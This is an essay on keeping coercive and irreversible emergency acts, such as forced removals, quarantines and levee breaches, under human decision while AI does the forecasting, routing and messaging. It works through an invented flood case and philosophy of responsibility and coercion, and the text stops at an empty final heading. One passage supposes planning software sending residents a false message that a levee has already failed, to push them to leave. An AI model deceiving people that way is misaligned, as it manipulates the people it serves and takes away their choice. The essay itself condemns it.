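# Keeping Coercion in Human Hands When AI Runs Emergency Planning

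## The proposal and the background it needs

Emergency management is the public work of preparing for disasters such as floods, fires and epidemics, responding to them, and helping people recover. Most of this work involves information, such as estimating where the water will be tomorrow, choosing roads for the buses, counting shelter beds and telling the public what to do. Artificial intelligence can already do some of this faster than a team of officials. A smaller part of the work is coercion, such as when a police officer orders a family out of its house, a health officer confines a traveler, or an engineer cuts a levee and floods somebody's fields.

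Under the proposal, AI systems forecast, plan, allocate vehicles and supplies, and communicate. People carry out every act that is coercive or irreversible. For example, the software may recommend which houses to evacuate, but a person has to decide to order the evacuation, and people have to go door to door to carry it out.

Emergencies reward speed and central coordination, which are good reasons to give the planning to software that works quickly and can take in every report at once. Governments also give these reasons for using force without the usual checks, arguing that there is no time for a hearing and that the people at the center know things a judge or legislator does not. A capable planning system strengthens both arguments. The better and faster the plan, the more a pause for human approval looks like a deadly delay, and the easier it becomes to let the plan proceed to the use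 of force without that approval. Under the proposal, officials use the software to plan quickly but do not accept speed as a reason to skip the human decision at the end. It is unclear whether they can keep to this when they have a few minutes to decide and the software is usually right.

### Emergency powers

An emergency power legally allows officials to do, for a limited time, what they ordinarily may not. An evacuation order is an instruction to leave an area. Quarantine confines people who may have caught a disease but are not yet ill. A curfew keeps people off the streets at set hours. Requisition allows the government to take private property, such as trucks, fuel or hotel rooms, for public use, usually with compensation later.

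Elected executives and the officials under them normally hold these powers. In the United States, governors, county executives and mayors order most evacuations and curfews, and state and local health officers order most quarantines. The federal government has quarantine powers at the borders and between states. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that move people, bar them from places or take their property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

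Jurisdictions differ considerably in how they enforce evacuation orders. In Texas, a mayor or county judge who orders an evacuation may also authorize reasonable force against people who stay. Elsewhere, people who ignore a "mandatory" order may face no more than a fine or a warning that nobody will rescue them.

In nearly all of these arrangements, an executive signs an order, enforcement follows within hours, and a court reviews it afterwards, if at all. Until then, the only check is the judgment of the people who sign the order and carry it out. If software takes over both jobs, very little remains to stop a mistaken plan before it affects people.

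### What AI does in emergencies now

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the American market for the research organization RAND, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. About 53 percent of the products are for responding to disasters, 36 percent for recovering from them and 12 percent for preparing for them. The survey did not test any product or observe anyone using one. From the available evidence, Jensen and colleagues think most state and local emergency offices are still in the earliest stages of adopting AI, with larger and richer offices ahead.

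Forecasting is probably the most advanced use of AI in emergency planning. Writing for Google, Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, claim that the company's models predict river floods up to seven days ahead, flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. These are Google's figures for its own models, and maximum lead times don't show how often the forecasts are wrong. Part of the appeal is that a model trained on past weather can produce a very local forecast almost at once, whereas a conventional forecast solves physical equations, which takes a great deal of computing when the area is small. Subimal Ghosh of IIT Bombay told The Indian Express (*From Nepal to India, how AI is improving disaster management*) that this works well for extreme rain and flooding in Mumbai.

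In a more modest plan, Honolulu's city council set aside $300,000 for a flood detection system that will use machine learning to analyze camera and gauge data and flag threats. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* (2026), the head of the city's emergency department expects a pilot before the fiscal year ends in June, and he promised the council that an official would review and verify all of the system's findings.

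After a disaster, AI can help find the damage. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) relays a Microsoft report on HASTE, a tool that aid groups used to identify the worst-hit areas after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026. An operator labels some damaged and undamaged buildings on satellite or aerial images, trains a model for that event, and reviews its estimates. The model then assesses a wider area. In its documentation, Microsoft calls the resulting maps preliminary and asks for human validation. The World Food Programme reports that its tool SKAI delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77 percent lower cost. Both organizations are describing their own tools, and faster assessment does not necessarily mean faster help.

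The evidence on routing and allocation comes more from research papers than from control rooms. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies. One system it describes, RescueMe, maps evacuation routes from live data. Another, DisasterResponseGPT, is a language model supplied with response guidelines. It produces several action plans within seconds for a person to validate. Domfeh and Dancy see promise in such systems but want rigorous tests under real conditions, and they worry that responders will rely on the systems too much.

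The use of AI in call handling is further behind. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, found officials who would like AI to help the call centers that serve survivors. They also mention one city that is building AI into its dispatch software so that notifications go out automatically once a person has approved them. Neither example is a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency.

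Public messages are different because anyone with a chatbot can write one. After Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a jet of high winds might strike. The graphic he published got people's attention, as he wanted, but it was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes the case and reports that most agencies do not permit their employees to use generative AI and that most experts believe its use is widespread anyway. Chatbots are tempting because emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave things out, and a chatbot can fix the prose.

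RAND found that most of the products need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. It also found that coordination between organizations, which is supposed to justify a central planner, is among the tasks the market serves worst. A city that adopted the proposal today would have to combine many narrow tools, some of which would stop working if the network failed.

### What practitioners want and what they distrust

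The fullest account of practitioners' views comes from workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 people from 37 American organizations. The group was small, and the initiative that convened it promotes responsible adoption of AI, so firm opponents may have stayed away.

These people most want help making sense of information. They told Greenberg and Anderson that they filter "white noise" from many platforms and copy data by hand from one system to another. They named 40 promising uses. Prediction and synthesizing reports came up most often, planning came up about half as often, and many hoped to hand over grant paperwork and email. None of the uses is enforcing an order, but a few come close. For example, software that identifies "triggers for action" in a plan may well be identifying when to order an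 evacuation.

Participants doubted AI's accuracy and worried about privacy. They also feared that using it would reduce oversight and erode the knowledge, experience and empathy that the job needs. Some already use language models through personal accounts. In organizations that have not approved any model, managers worry that staff, especially less experienced staff, will miss errors in a model's output and act on them. Few participants feared losing their jobs, because most offices have hardly any staff. Greenberg and Anderson cite a 2025 study by Argonne National Laboratory in which more than half of local emergency agencies had one full-time employee or none. In an office that small, one person is likely to read, check and approve the software's advice, and may be doing so after a night without sleep.

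Others writing about emergency management also divide the work between people and AI. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) presents AI as a way to free capacity for "mission-critical work only people can do". *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, a review of 27 articles and reports by Shams, a doctoral student, likewise concludes that AI should collaborate with human authority and not replace it, though most of the studies behind that conclusion are conceptual or rest on simulations. Both divide the work by ability, leaving people the tasks that machines do badly. Under the proposal, the division depends on the kind of act, so a person would have to order and carry out a forced removal even if software chose the households better than any official could. This stronger claim needs reasons that still hold as the software improves.

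### Terms

A *coercive act*, such as detention, forced removal or seizure, makes people comply by force or by a credible threat of force or penalty. An *irreversible act* is one whose main effects nobody can undo soon enough to matter without unacceptable harm or expense, whether or not it coerces anyone. The *coercive step* is the point in an operation at which people decide on a coercive or irreversible act and carry it out. The *approver* is the person whose decision the act requires, and the *enforcer* is the person who physically does it, such as a police officer, a soldier or an engineer.

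A *decision support system* is software that analyzes, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. HASTE is one, and so is a language model that drafts an action plan for an official to sign.

With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it, as when a floodgate closes automatically while an operator watches, ready to override it. The difference matters most when the person is slow, distracted or missing, because the system then acts only in the second arrangement. Greenberg and Anderson use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, for the principle that AI augments human judgment and that officials stay accountable for decisions based on it. The narrower sense is more useful here because an official can be accountable for a decision she never saw. Even when approval is required, a person can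 give it without the understanding, time or power to decide anything. This concern underlies the demand for *meaningful human control* in the debate about autonomous weapons.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists have measured it in experiments. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's correct advice. The same approver can show both, and reducing one may worsen the other. For example, an official who has heard all week about the software's mistakes will catch more of them but also reject more good advice. Shams notes that there is little research on how emergency decision makers decide when to rely on an AI system and when to override it.

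### The flood case

The following case is invented. Its numbers describe no real city, and they serve only to give the arguments something definite to work on.

A levee protects a city from a river. An AI system forecasts that the river will overtop the levee (rise above its crest) in 10 hours. The system updates the river forecast, routes evacuation buses and drafts alerts. It also produces two things on the other side of the proposal's line: a list of 400 households for forced removal, and a recommendation to breach a levee upstream, which would flood farmland and lower the water before it reaches the city.

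The removal is coercive. An official with the legal power has to approve it, and police officers have to go to the doors. The breach, which engineers would carry out, is irreversible because nobody can put the water back. Governments have done this before. In May 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers blew open the levee at Birds Point, Missouri, and flooded about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland, to lower the river at Cairo, Illinois.

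Either recommendation may be wrong, but refusing to follow it may also be a mistake. If the forecast is too high, police force families out of houses that would have stayed dry, and farmers lose their land to protect a levee that would have held. If the forecast is right and officials hesitate, people may drown in houses the software had listed early enough to evacuate.

Having only 10 hours is part of the difficulty. With the seven days' notice that Google claims for some river floods, officials could check the list house by house, send engineers to inspect both levees and let a judge hear the farmers. In 10 hours they can do only some of this, and the driving, door-knocking and digging have to fit into the same 10 hours.

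## Deciding what the human is there to add

However accurate the software becomes, a city may want a person to decide on forced removals so that somebody answers for them afterwards. Using force against a particular family also calls for moral judgment about that family, and a person can refuse to order it. The law may also give only a certain office the power to decide.

A designer who writes "human approval required" without choosing among these reasons may serve none of them. If the mayor signs the whole list at once, the order may be lawful, but nobody has thought about any particular family. A police officer at the door can see the oxygen machine in the hallway, but in most places he cannot legally order the evacuation. If the aim is to keep refusal possible, the city has to protect the people who refuse, which a better approval screen will not do.

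### Someone to answer for the act

Much of the philosophical debate about machines and force starts with blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. In his account, a person is responsible for an act only if she knows the facts about it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this account because the manufacturer specifies in a manual how the machine will behave. An operator who uses it as the manual specifies takes over control and responsibility, but if the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

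A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

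Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. If every machine came with an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. A one-person emergency office may likewise buy a flood model because nobody there can do what it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. A just war, in his view, requires that somebody can be held responsible for such deaths. He thinks it would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, since they may have warned the buyers of the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as she would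 in firing artillery, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame her for its choice. Holding the machine responsible would mean being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but understand too little to be blamed themselves.

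A program that lists households has much less independence than Sparrow's aircraft. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for existing weapons and that requiring human approval avoids the problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon human approval as combat speeds up. But he describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, based almost entirely on those marks, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if they are wrong. An approver with 400 addresses on a screen is in much the same position.

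Several philosophers reply that there is no responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow with the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Adults who give a dangerous task to someone not quite competent to do it are negligent, and so are people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that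 a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like someone signing a blank check.

In the flood case these replies seem largely right. A mayor who adopts the software knowing its error rate can be held responsible for that choice, and so can a vendor who conceals a flaw. But the replies make it harder to argue for keeping a person at the coercive step. If the mayor is responsible because she deployed the system, she is responsible whether or not anybody reads the list, so a city could automate every removal and still have someone to hold responsible for each one.

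Simpson and Müller concede a smaller gap, in blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which the two call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in a rain that comes once in 300 years, and it would have been wasteful to build for such a rain, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For a drug, the tolerance may be a rate, such as one patient in 1,000 suffering hallucinations. The company that sells the drug is responsible for those hallucinations but not to blame for them.

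Suppose a city likewise accepts that one listed household in 20 will turn out to have been safe. Police then remove 20 families needlessly, and nobody is to blame. Those families may not want anyone punished, but they will want to know why officers came to their houses. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war have a right to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. The same seems fair for a family forced out of its home. Telling them that the error rate was acceptable is a poor answer, and a better one has to come from someone who considered their house before the police went there. This is the best argument from answerability for having a human decide at the coercive step, and it requires an approver who knows a lot about the cases she decides.

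### Blame without control

A city can also make someone accountable for everything while giving them very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, which protects the technology's reputation.

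One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that they should have left running. They had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also failed to fix a recurring problem with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

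In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the automatic system handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

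Elish attributes this partly to the rules. American regulations make the pilot the "final authority" over the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned. Elish does not conclude that airlines should abandon automation, which has made flying much safer.

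An approval screen could easily have the same defect. Suppose the vendor guarantees the approver an hour to review the list, or nine seconds per household. She approves it, and a man dies of a heart attack while officers remove him from a house that stays dry. The records will show that the software produced its list on time, the approver had her hour, and she pressed the button.

Early publicity makes the human operator more likely to be blamed for a system's failure. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she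 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish contrasts such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, the manufacturer was already considered responsible. A wrongful removal during a flood will be in the news that night, before anyone has examined the software.

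Giving an approver only a button defeats the purpose of having somebody answerable. She can't explain to the man's family why the police came, because the list was all she knew. Punishing her will not improve the next list, and it takes pressure off the managers and vendors who could. By Matthias's test she was never responsible, since she neither knew the facts nor had a real alternative. To be answerable, she would need to see why the software listed a house, have time to look into doubtful cases, and be able to order an alternative, such as sending an officer to check.

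### Judgment about a particular person

The dignity argument holds that nobody should be subjected to force by something that cannot understand what it is doing, even if nothing goes wrong. A machine that pulls a woman out of her house doesn't understand that this is her home or that she is frightened, so, the argument goes, it treats her as an object.

Sparrow makes a version of this point in his earlier paper, where he writes that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he bases an objection to autonomous weapons on the respect owed to enemy combatants. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument, that moral reasoning cannot be written down as rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects that argument and Sparrow's responsibility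 gap, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

The usual reply is that victims care about the outcome. A soldier hit by a shell gains nothing from the gunner's humanity, and a family in the path of a flood mainly wants to live. People who use force can also be contemptuous or cruel. A response to Sparrow's 2016 paper, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Sparrow partly answers this in his 2007 paper, which condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody decides who dies. So he wouldn't accept armies' existing use of mindless weapons as a defense. But shells are as mindless as mines, so the moral difference on this view seems to be whether a person made a decision about the people the weapon hits.

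Public opinion is mixed. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, however, the best predictor of support was whether respondents thought AI was beneficial in general, and principled opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for the fully autonomous case. Jungherr and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some opponents objected on principle while others were concerned about results. So the reply that only the outcome matters reflects only some people's views. The respondents were judging weapons from a distance, though, and people facing removal from their homes might answer differently.

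Whether a machine can fail to respect someone is harder to settle than what a person at the door can do. Suppose a woman refuses to leave because her husband depends on an oxygen machine and she doubts that the shelter has electricity. An officer who listens can call an ambulance or check whether the shelter has power, so what she says changes what happens to her. An approver who sees only an address can't do this. If the human is there to provide moral judgment about the particular person, someone has to be in contact with the household and free to act on what they hear.

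This practical version of the argument could weaken as the technology improves, because software that talks to residents might learn about the oxygen machine sooner than a tired officer would. A designer who still insisted on having a person would then have to rely on the claim about respect, and admit that many thoughtful people reject it.

### Lawful authority

Legal authority comes with an office, regardless of who has the best judgment. Texas law lets a county judge order an evacuation but not a hydrologist, even one who understands the flood better. The judge's power has limits, and voters can remove her if they dislike how she uses it. If the human is there to supply legal authority, the approver must hold the right office, know the conditions the law sets, and make the decision herself, so an employee of the software company cannot press "approve" for her.

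A legislature could, however, change the law to authorize automatic removals. A city needs the right official today because the law requires one, but that is not a reason for legislators to keep the requirement. To justify keeping it, they would have to appeal to the other purposes of human involvement, including the power to refuse, which can restrain a government as well as correct a plan.

### If the software decides better

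All of this may result in deaths. Simpson and Müller report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that using autonomous weapons is justified so long as it would result in fewer deaths than using human soldiers.

The objection can hold even when the official is fairly good. Suppose again that 20 of the 400 households are on the list by mistake and 380 are in real danger. The official catches half of the mistakes and wrongly removes only one in 20 of the households that belong on the list. She spares 10 households a needless removal from their homes but takes 19 endangered households off the list, so the software alone would have protected more people.

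*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like direct evidence for the objection. The system the researchers built made correct decisions 88 percent of the time, compared with 63.34 percent for people with experience of disasters. The paper's headline figure of 38.93 percent higher accuracy is a relative increase, equivalent to about 25 percentage points.

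The 61 participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" in disaster management, and 52 of them were Indian. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. They completed 421 scenarios on a website, each with up to five steps. They first judged whether a tweet with a picture was informative about a disaster, and then what kind of humanitarian issue a second tweet concerned. In the remaining steps, they judged how severe the damage was in a third tweet, a satellite image and a drone image. At any step they could ask for more data at a small penalty. The system did the same task. Image and text classifiers gave a confidence score to each possible answer, and then a second program, trained by trial and error, used the scores to choose.

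The participants did not see those scores. Always picking the classifiers' top answer was already right 82 percent of the time, so about three-quarters of the system's lead over the participants came from information they did not have. The proposal would pair a person with the software, which Dcruz and colleagues did not test.

The standard of correctness also favored the system. An answer was correct if it matched the dataset's label, and the researchers had merged some labels, so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in the satellite images and as "no damage" in the drone images. The classifiers learned these conventions from tens of thousands of examples, while the participants had a tutorial. Stakeholders and victims both scored roughly 65 percent, which suggests that the task drew little on what emergency managers know.

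Some of the reported results are inconsistent. Dcruz and colleagues say the system earned a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but they give its average score as 1.4. Even if it had scored the minimum of -5 in every other scenario, its average would be about 4.6.

The study is reasonable evidence that a trained system sorts disaster pictures into a dataset's categories better than unaided people do. The proposal already gives that job to the software. Nobody in the study decided whether to force a family out of its house, and Dcruz and colleagues say that safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions are essential before practical use. But the objection doesn't depend on this study. Its classifiers were of a kind already old in 2025, and it would be unwise to base the case for a human decision on the hope that software won't improve.

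If better software does come, the harm from waiting for a human decision depends on which actions have to wait. Under the proposal, the warnings and buses go out without anyone's approval, so the 19 households can still leave. Only force against the people who stay has to wait. Some of these people are adults who understand the danger, and it is debatable whether the state should save them against their will. Others are children, or people who cannot leave without help, and for them the delay may be fatal. The objection is stronger for the upstream levee, because the whole city bears the risk while engineers wait for a signature.

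It also matters what the software is better at. Breaching the levee may save the most lives and still put the loss on farmers who gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons, think the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and a forecast cannot answer that question for the farmers. Still, fairness and answerability are not worth any number of deaths. At some point a city that insists on a human decision is doing something indefensible, and it can judge where that point lies only if it knows what it expects the person to contribute:

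| Purpose | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Freedom to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone answerable for the act | Why the software listed this household, and how often it is wrong | Enough to look into doubtful cases | Power to change the list or order a check | A real alternative to approving |
| Moral judgment about the particular person | What the resident says and what is visible at the house | A conversation with the household | Power to delay removal or call other help | Permission to leave a household in place |
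| Lawful authority | The legal conditions and limits of the order | Enough to confirm that the conditions hold | The office that the law names | Discretion not to issue the order |
| Possibility of refusal | What the order will do, and to whom | Enough to object before the act | A role without which the act cannot go ahead | Protection from punishment for refusing |

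## Sorting acts: which ones a person must perform

Before the river rises, officials using the proposal have to decide which acts are coercive or irreversible. A duty officer at three in the morning should reach the same answer as a lawyer with a week to think. Officials can sort most acts by asking whether the act coerces anyone and, if not, whether somebody could undo it in time. A person has to decide on any act that coerces someone or that nobody could undo in time.

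### Whether the act coerces anyone

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On Nozick's account, P coerces Q into not doing something if P threatens a consequence for doing it, the threat makes doing it substantially less attractive, P makes the threat for that purpose, and Q refrains at least partly to avoid the consequence. A county judge coerces a family if she announces a $500 fine for staying in the flood zone and they leave to avoid paying it. Offering free hotel rooms to people who leave is not coercion on this account.

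The fine and the free hotel room both make leaving more attractive than staying, so Nozick needs a way to tell threats from offers. He compares each proposal with the normal and expected course of events. The fine is a threat because it makes staying worse than usual, when people who stay at home pay no fine. The free room is an offer, since people who leave normally pay for their own hotels.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick uses whichever of these two standards the slave would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected that the usual course of events is an unstable standard. In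 his example, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, relies more heavily on morality. In his theory, a proposal coerces someone if it is wrong to make and leaves the person no reasonable alternative to complying. Whether the proposal is a threat depends mainly on what the person has a right to expect, but Wertheimer thinks different baselines suit different questions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Coercion*).

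Suppose the city announces that rescue boats will not come for people who stay. Boats normally do come, so the announcement is a threat when judged against the usual course of events. On Wertheimer's view, whether it is a threat depends on whether the city owes these people a rescue. If the current will be too strong for any boat, the city is only warning them about the river, and neither philosopher would call that coercion.

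Wertheimer's account may be better for judging an act afterwards, but it is a poor way to sort acts in advance. A justified evacuation order wrongs nobody, so on his account it may not be coercive. A city that sorted acts this way would have to decide whether a removal was justified, which is the approver's job, before it knew whether a person had to consider the removal. The city should instead sort acts by comparing them with what residents could ordinarily expect.

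Nozick's account also needs changes. He counts an attempt as coercion only if the target gives in, as E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* notes. Officials can't know beforehand who will give in, so they should count the threat itself. His account also doesn't cover an officer who picks a man up and carries him out, because the officer proposes nothing. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson observes that most work since Nozick explains coercion by how the target's situation changes, and he argues for paying more attention to the coercer. That attention matters when four armed officers come to a family's door and politely ask them to leave. If the family reasonably believes that the officers will use force after a refusal, the request is a threat.

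The software can usually handle offers. Anderson's *Coercive Wage Offers* reports that most scholars in the last century held that offers cannot coerce, though some now argue that they can. A city's offer is suspect when it meets a need the city created. If officials shut off a district's water and then hand out bottles only at the shelter, they have threatened people with thirst.

### Whether anyone could undo it in time

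If an act coerces nobody, officials should ask how long a mistake would take to correct, what the correction would cost, and when the harm would become permanent. A dispatcher who finds a bus on the wrong street can turn it around in ten minutes. Engineers can eventually rebuild a breached levee, but the farmers lose their crops on the first night. The city should set the limit on cost in advance, because officials in a hurry can persuade themselves that almost any cost is tolerable.

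The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversible acts deserve extra caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, they considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much the development will be worth. Someone who waits can still develop the land later, but development cannot be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. So the expected benefit of developing now has to be large enough to make up for the lost choice, even for someone who does not mind risk.

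The upstream levee shows how much keeping a choice open can be worth. Suppose everyone has left both areas, so only property is at stake. A breach would cost the farmers $40 million. If the river overtops the city's levee, the city loses $200 million, and a breach would prevent all of that loss. The chance that the river will overtop is 50 percent. Breaching now costs $40 million for certain, while never breaching costs $100 million on average, so between those two choices the engineers should breach at once. But suppose a new gauge reading in two hours will show whether the river will overtop. If the engineers wait for it and breach only if the river will overtop, the average cost falls to $20 million, which is $20 million less than breaching now.

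Waiting can also make a breach less effective. Let *p* be the chance that the river will overtop, *C* the cost of a breach, and *d* the extra damage from breaching late. Waiting costs *p*(*C* + *d*) on average, so it is better than breaching now if *d* is less than *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With the numbers above, the engineers should wait unless the delay would add more than $40 million in damage. If the chance of overtopping is 90 percent, the limit falls to about $4.4 million. When the forecast is reliable, officials gain less by waiting as the predicted chance of overtopping rises.

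This calculation supports waiting for information, but it doesn't show that a person must sign off. Software could do the arithmetic, and the wait achieves nothing if nobody checks the gauge during the two hours. A person should be involved because a mistaken breach needs to be caught before it happens, while most of the software's other mistakes can be found and corrected afterwards. The arithmetic also leaves out who bears the loss.

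### The flood case sorted

| Act | Does it coerce anyone? | Could anyone undo it in time? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the river forecast | No | Yes, until people act on it | Software |
| Routing evacuation buses | No | Usually, by turning a bus around | Software, using priorities that officials set |
| Drafting alerts and sending advice to leave | No | Mostly, by sending a correction | Software |
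| Announcing an evacuation order that carries a penalty | Yes | Only before people obey it | An official decides, software sends her text |
| Listing 400 households for removal | Not until someone acts on the list | Yes, by striking off names | Software |
| Ordering a household's removal | Yes | Only before officers act | The official with the legal power |
| Removing the household | Yes | No, if someone suffers an injury or a heart attack | Police officers |
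| Recommending the upstream breach | No | Yes, by rejecting the advice | Software |
| Ordering the breach | It imposes a loss but demands nothing | Only before the work starts | The official with the legal power |
| Breaching the levee | The same | No | Engineers |

Some of these answers are matters of degree. A correction to an alert may come too late for people already on the road. In January 2018 a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The table assigns evacuation advice to the software because a needless drive to a shelter is usually a small harm and a late warning can be fatal. A city whose only road out is dangerous might assign it to a person instead.

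### Cases that are hard to sort

An alert may warn of a legal penalty, such as a fine for anyone in a district who is on the street after eight. The official who imposed the curfew made that threat, and software that passes on her words adds nothing to it. But if the forecast changes and the software extends the curfew to three more streets, the software has threatened several hundred people whom no official considered. So the official must approve the area and the hours as well as the wording, and any later change to them.

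Rationing can kill people without coercing anyone. Suppose nine households call for rescue and the city has six boats. Whoever assigns the boats threatens nobody, but people in the other three houses may drown, and nobody can undo that. Strictly, then, a person should decide, but requiring a dispatcher to approve every boat may delay all nine rescues. It is better for officials to set the priorities beforehand, such as whether a house with children comes before a house with more people. The software applies them at once and alerts the dispatcher whenever it leaves someone in mortal danger without a boat, so that she can call the next county or change the order. This is pre-authorization, a human decision made in advance that a defined act may follow automatically under defined conditions. It requires officials to say openly whom they would leave until last, which they may be reluctant to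 do.

An automatic barrier across a flooding underpass physically stops drivers, and driving around it is often an offense, so it coerces them. Yet railroad crossings have had automatic gates for generations, and hardly anyone thinks a person should lower each one. People decided in advance when the gate closes, it reopens within minutes, and drivers can usually go another way. But if a barrier closes the only road out of a neighborhood, it confines the people behind it, much as a quarantine would, and an official should decide at the time whether to close it.

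A power cut is reversible for most people. An electric company may shut off a district before water reaches its equipment and restore service the next day. But if a man there depends on an oxygen machine with a four-hour battery, and crews need six hours to restore power, the cut is irreversible for him. Officials should therefore compare how long a correction takes with how long the most vulnerable person affected can wait. The same cut is also coercive if the city uses it to drive out people who have refused to leave.

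A list of people to detain does nothing by itself, so software may write one. During an epidemic it might name 200 travelers who probably caught the disease. Coercion begins when a health officer orders a traveler confined, and she has to decide that for each traveler. If she never strikes off a name, or the police treat the list as their order, the software is in effect deciding whom to detain.

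A message can also move people as effectively as force. Suppose some residents ignore the advice to leave, and the software sends them a false message that the levee has already failed. The message is not coercive, because it uses no force and threatens no penalty, but it takes away their chance to decide for themselves. Requiring an official to approve it would not help much, because the official would then be lying too. The city should forbid such messages, whoever writes them. A frightening message may still be honest. Before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, an official in Rockport, Texas, advised people who insisted on staying to write their names and Social Security numbers on their arms, which accurately conveyed that they might die.

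### Lines that law already draws

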